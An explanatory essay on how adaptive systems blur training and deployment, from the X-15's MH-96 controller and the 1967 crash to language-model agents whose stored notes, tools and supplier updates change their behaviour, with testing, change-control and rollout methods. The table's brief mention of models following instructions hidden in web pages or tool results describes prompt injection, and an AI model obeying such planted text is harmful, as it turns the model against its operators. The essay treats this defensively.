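The inner loop flies the aircraft. It measures, for example, how fast the nose is rising, compares this with the desired rate, and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the error, by a factor called the gain. The outer loop measures how well the inner loop performs and adjusts the gain. In the four-part split, the inner loop's control law is the model, and the outer loop combines a parameter controller with an evaluator whose scores are used for learning.

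A simplified calculation shows why the outer loop is useful and also dangerous. If k is the gain and b is the effect of the control surfaces, the error after one step is

new error = (1 − k·b) × old error.

In thin air the surfaces have little effect, so b might be 0.1. A gain of 15 makes the multiplier −0.5, and the error halves at each step. As the aircraft descends into thicker air, b might rise to 0.2. The same gain now makes the multiplier −2, so the error doubles at each step and the aircraft swings further each time. The outer loop has to bring the gain below 10 before the swings become too large.

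NASA's X-15 rocket plane, which first flew in 1959, tested this idea. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It monitored the frequencies where instability would first appear, reduced the gain if it detected oscillation there, and otherwise raised it. This kept the gain close to the highest stable value. The system flew 65 times, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), and pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two.

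On 15 November 1967, after an electrical disturbance, an X-15 drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the aircraft's adaptive controller, the MH-96, went into a sustained oscillation that prevented him from pulling out of the dive. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstructed the flight in simulation. They represented the disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and the simulated aircraft drifted, spun and oscillated much as the real one had. A modern adaptive controller, designed with a proof of stability, recovered from the same fault. They conclude that all of the programme's nearly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller. One assumed fault is too little evidence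 for that conclusion, especially since their simulation did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin.

The accident had causes besides adaptation. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, found that electrical and instrument failures and poorly designed displays affected the pilot's decisions. But NASA was still investigating the control system's odd behaviour 47 years later, which illustrates how hard it is to explain a failure when the parameters were changing at the time.

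### What verifying an adaptive controller would take

NASA's Langley Research Center and Honeywell later studied for the FAA how an adaptive system could meet civil software standards. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues point out in *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016) that engineers can predict such a system's performance only if they know its learning history. Two identical aircraft could respond differently to the same gust because one had flown through rough air an hour earlier.

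They conclude that certification can't rest mainly on testing. A controller with ten adjustable parameters and ten settings for each has ten billion combinations, before anyone considers the order in which it reaches them. Wilkinson and colleagues would instead start with a safety case for the whole system, derive limits on the adaptation from it, and use mathematical proof to show that the controller is safe within those limits. They want requirements to cover:

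- when the controller may adapt;
- the range that each learned parameter must stay within;
- how a monitor detects a violation, and what takes over.

In the earlier formula, Θ is now a known set instead of a single point, and engineers try to prove the requirement for every value in it. The adaptation rule and the limits stay frozen. Engineers also have to check how the parameters move between values, because a sudden jump back to a safe default can disturb the aircraft. The controller should stop learning when its data are mostly noise, or it may drift away from a good setting during a calm flight.

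The plan is plausible, but Wilkinson and colleagues only applied it on paper to an example controller and didn't finish the analysis. They found no established way to divide the learned states into a manageable number of classes, or to measure how many of them the checks had covered. For controllers that rebuild their own control law after damage, they thought it might be impossible to set useful limits or provide a backup. No commercial aircraft used an adaptive flight controller when they wrote.

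They contrast this with gain scheduling, in which the controller looks up its gain in a fixed table, for example by airspeed. The controller's behaviour changes in flight, but engineers choose every entry beforehand and can verify it by standard methods. Where a table is good enough, it keeps training and deployment apart with few drawbacks.

### Language models that change without retraining

A language model can change its behaviour while its weights stay frozen. Its output y depends on the weights θ, the request x, and the context c, which is all the other text it receives with the request:

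y = M(θ, c, x).

Fixing θ keeps training and deployment apart only if c is fixed too. If the railway used a language-model agent to turn crack alerts into crew visits, the agent might store a note, after three false alarms at one junction, that alerts there are unreliable. A month later it could dismiss an alert about a real crack there, although nobody had retrained anything.

This agent is a learning system under the broad definition in *Models of Learning Systems*, because it uses information from one interaction to perform better in later ones. The 1978 article even counts databases that update stored facts as learning systems. The article's blackboard is closer to an agent's memory than anything in the newer diagram. The table matches each source of change to the closest of the four parts.

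| What changes | Closest part | Does the separation hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, or system prompt | Model, since the text shapes every answer much as parameters do | Yes, if the developer freezes the text along with the weights |
| Worked examples in the context | Data channel, though the examples do the work of training data | Only if the developer chooses and fixes them |
| Notes the agent stores | Parameters, with the model acting as its own parameter controller | No |
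| Results from tools and web pages | Data channel | Yes for plain data; no if the model follows instructions hidden in them |
| A new model from the supplier | Model | Only if the customer can keep the old version |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that updates to an agent's prompts, memories or tools can remove safety behaviour that used to work while leaving the agent at least as capable. If developers also train the agent on its deployment logs, they may teach it the attacks that users tried on it.

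A supplier can change a deployed model without the customer doing anything. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered through the same service. Accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. In their first draft, they had tested only prime numbers and reported a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, largely because the March version usually answered "prime" and the June version usually answered "not prime". Testing only primes had exaggerated the change, but a customer who had tested the March version would still have had to test again.

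Methods for testing changing agents are at an early stage. Bensalem and colleagues describe one proposal, Agent Behavioral Contracts, which requires an agent to meet its contract with a probability of at least p over a window of k steps, and states how confident the tester is in that figure. It detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This comparison favours contracts, because an agent without one has no rule to check its conduct against. Bensalem and colleagues still list the behaviour of contracts under drift as an open problem.

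They also cite a benchmark of 16 popular agents in which none scored above 60% for safety. The agents did much better on the content of their answers (68.4%) than on their behaviour (30.4%). The gap may have various causes, but it is a good reason to test the whole agent, including its tools and memory, and not only the model's text.

The railway could test the effect of the agent's memory by saving a copy of its notes each month and replaying the same 100 alerts about real cracks, once with the notes and once without. If the agent dismisses one alert without its notes and nine with them, the notes are probably causing the extra dismissals. However, this checks only the saved copies. If each of 100 notes may or may not appear in the context, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts.

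### Agreeing changes in advance

One response is to approve the method of change together with the product, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to do this in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, whether each will be automatic or manual, and whether it will reach every device or only those at some sites. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the new version, with acceptance criteria set in advance. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. All changes must keep the device within its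 intended use. In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with an early plan of this kind.

A similar plan for the rail classifier might allow monthly retraining on photographs from the same type of camera, with a fixed limit on missed cracks. The plan should compare every version with the original limit, because if each version were allowed to miss 0.5 percentage points more cracks than the one before, ten updates could raise the miss rate from 5% to 10%. Frequent updates also make it more likely that an unacceptable model enters service. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable models and the developer submits 12 of them in a year, the chance that at least one enters service is 46%.

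For periodic retraining, a plan of this kind restores most of the separation between training and deployment, because each version is fixed while in use and has its own test result. But the plan also has to specify where the labels come from. Otherwise the railway could follow it perfectly and still train its classifiers to ignore faint cracks. The approach suits changes that a manufacturer can describe beforehand, so it doesn't cover what an agent writes in its notes.

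### Releasing updates in stages

A developer can also limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it gradually. In a silent trial, the new model receives live data but nobody acts on its output. *DEPLOYR* reports silent trials of 12 models that predict the results of hospital laboratory tests. The models' scores were generally several percentage points lower than on historical data, partly because some information in the historical records wasn't available in time for a live prediction. The paper recommends basing the final decision to deploy on the silent trial, which is sound advice for any model trained on a database.

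On the railway, the old and new classifiers could run side by side for a month, during which the train photographs about 300 cracks. Crews would inspect each rail on which the two disagree. Suppose they find 13 cracks that only the new version flagged and 8 that only the old one flagged. That favours the new version, but chance would often produce a split this uneven even if the two were equally good. The comparison also would not detect cracks that both versions missed.

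A silent trial can't reveal a feedback loop, because nobody responds to the new model's verdicts. To detect one, the railway needs a live stage, perhaps on 5% of its network. Such a small stage limits the damage but produces evidence slowly. At about 15 cracks a month, a version that misses 12% of them would miss about two, while one that misses 5% would miss about one.

If the update turns out badly, the railway can return to the old version. Rollback restores the old parameters, but it doesn't find the cracks that the new version missed. The railway should also remove the labels it collected under the new version from later training sets. For an agent, engineers have to restore the memory as well as the model, or the old model will act on notes that the new one wrote. Some of an agent's actions, such as a message already sent to a crew, can't be reversed. Rollback would have done little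 to help Adams, because his controller failed within a single flight.

### Treating every change as a new version

The strictest policy gives each change a new version number and repeats the tests. Lawrence (2019), in *Data Science and Digital Systems*, would automate much of this. He wants developers to deploy model updates routinely and test continually that existing functions still work as the data change. This is probably the right balance for a shop's sales forecasts. A railway could also automate the tests, but it should still require a person's approval before release, because mistakes in the labels can carry over into the tests.

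A language model's version has to cover its weights, standing instructions, tools and stored notes. Lawrence proposes keeping a system's internal state in recorded data streams, outside the services that use it. Engineers could then reconstruct what the agent had in memory when it made a decision. A customer that can't keep the supplier's model at a fixed version has no such record, and would need to run the model on its own computers or find a supplier that gives notice of changes.

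This policy works for a frozen classifier, for scheduled retraining, and for an agent whose notes the developer clears after each task or approves in batches. It fails when the system changes faster than it can be tested. A flight controller that adjusts its gain ten times a second would produce 36,000 versions an hour. For such a controller, proven limits on the parameters can replace testing each version, if a safe fallback exists.

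None of these methods restores the separation for an agent that freely writes and reads its own notes. Engineers can set a safe range for a gain because they know how the aircraft responds to it, but nobody knows how to define a safe range for sentences. One new sentence may change how the agent treats every later request. Developers can still restrict what the agent can do. For example, the railway could let it schedule extra inspections but require a person to approve the dismissal of any alert. A bad note might then cause unnecessary inspections, but the agent could not dismiss a warning about a real crack on its own.
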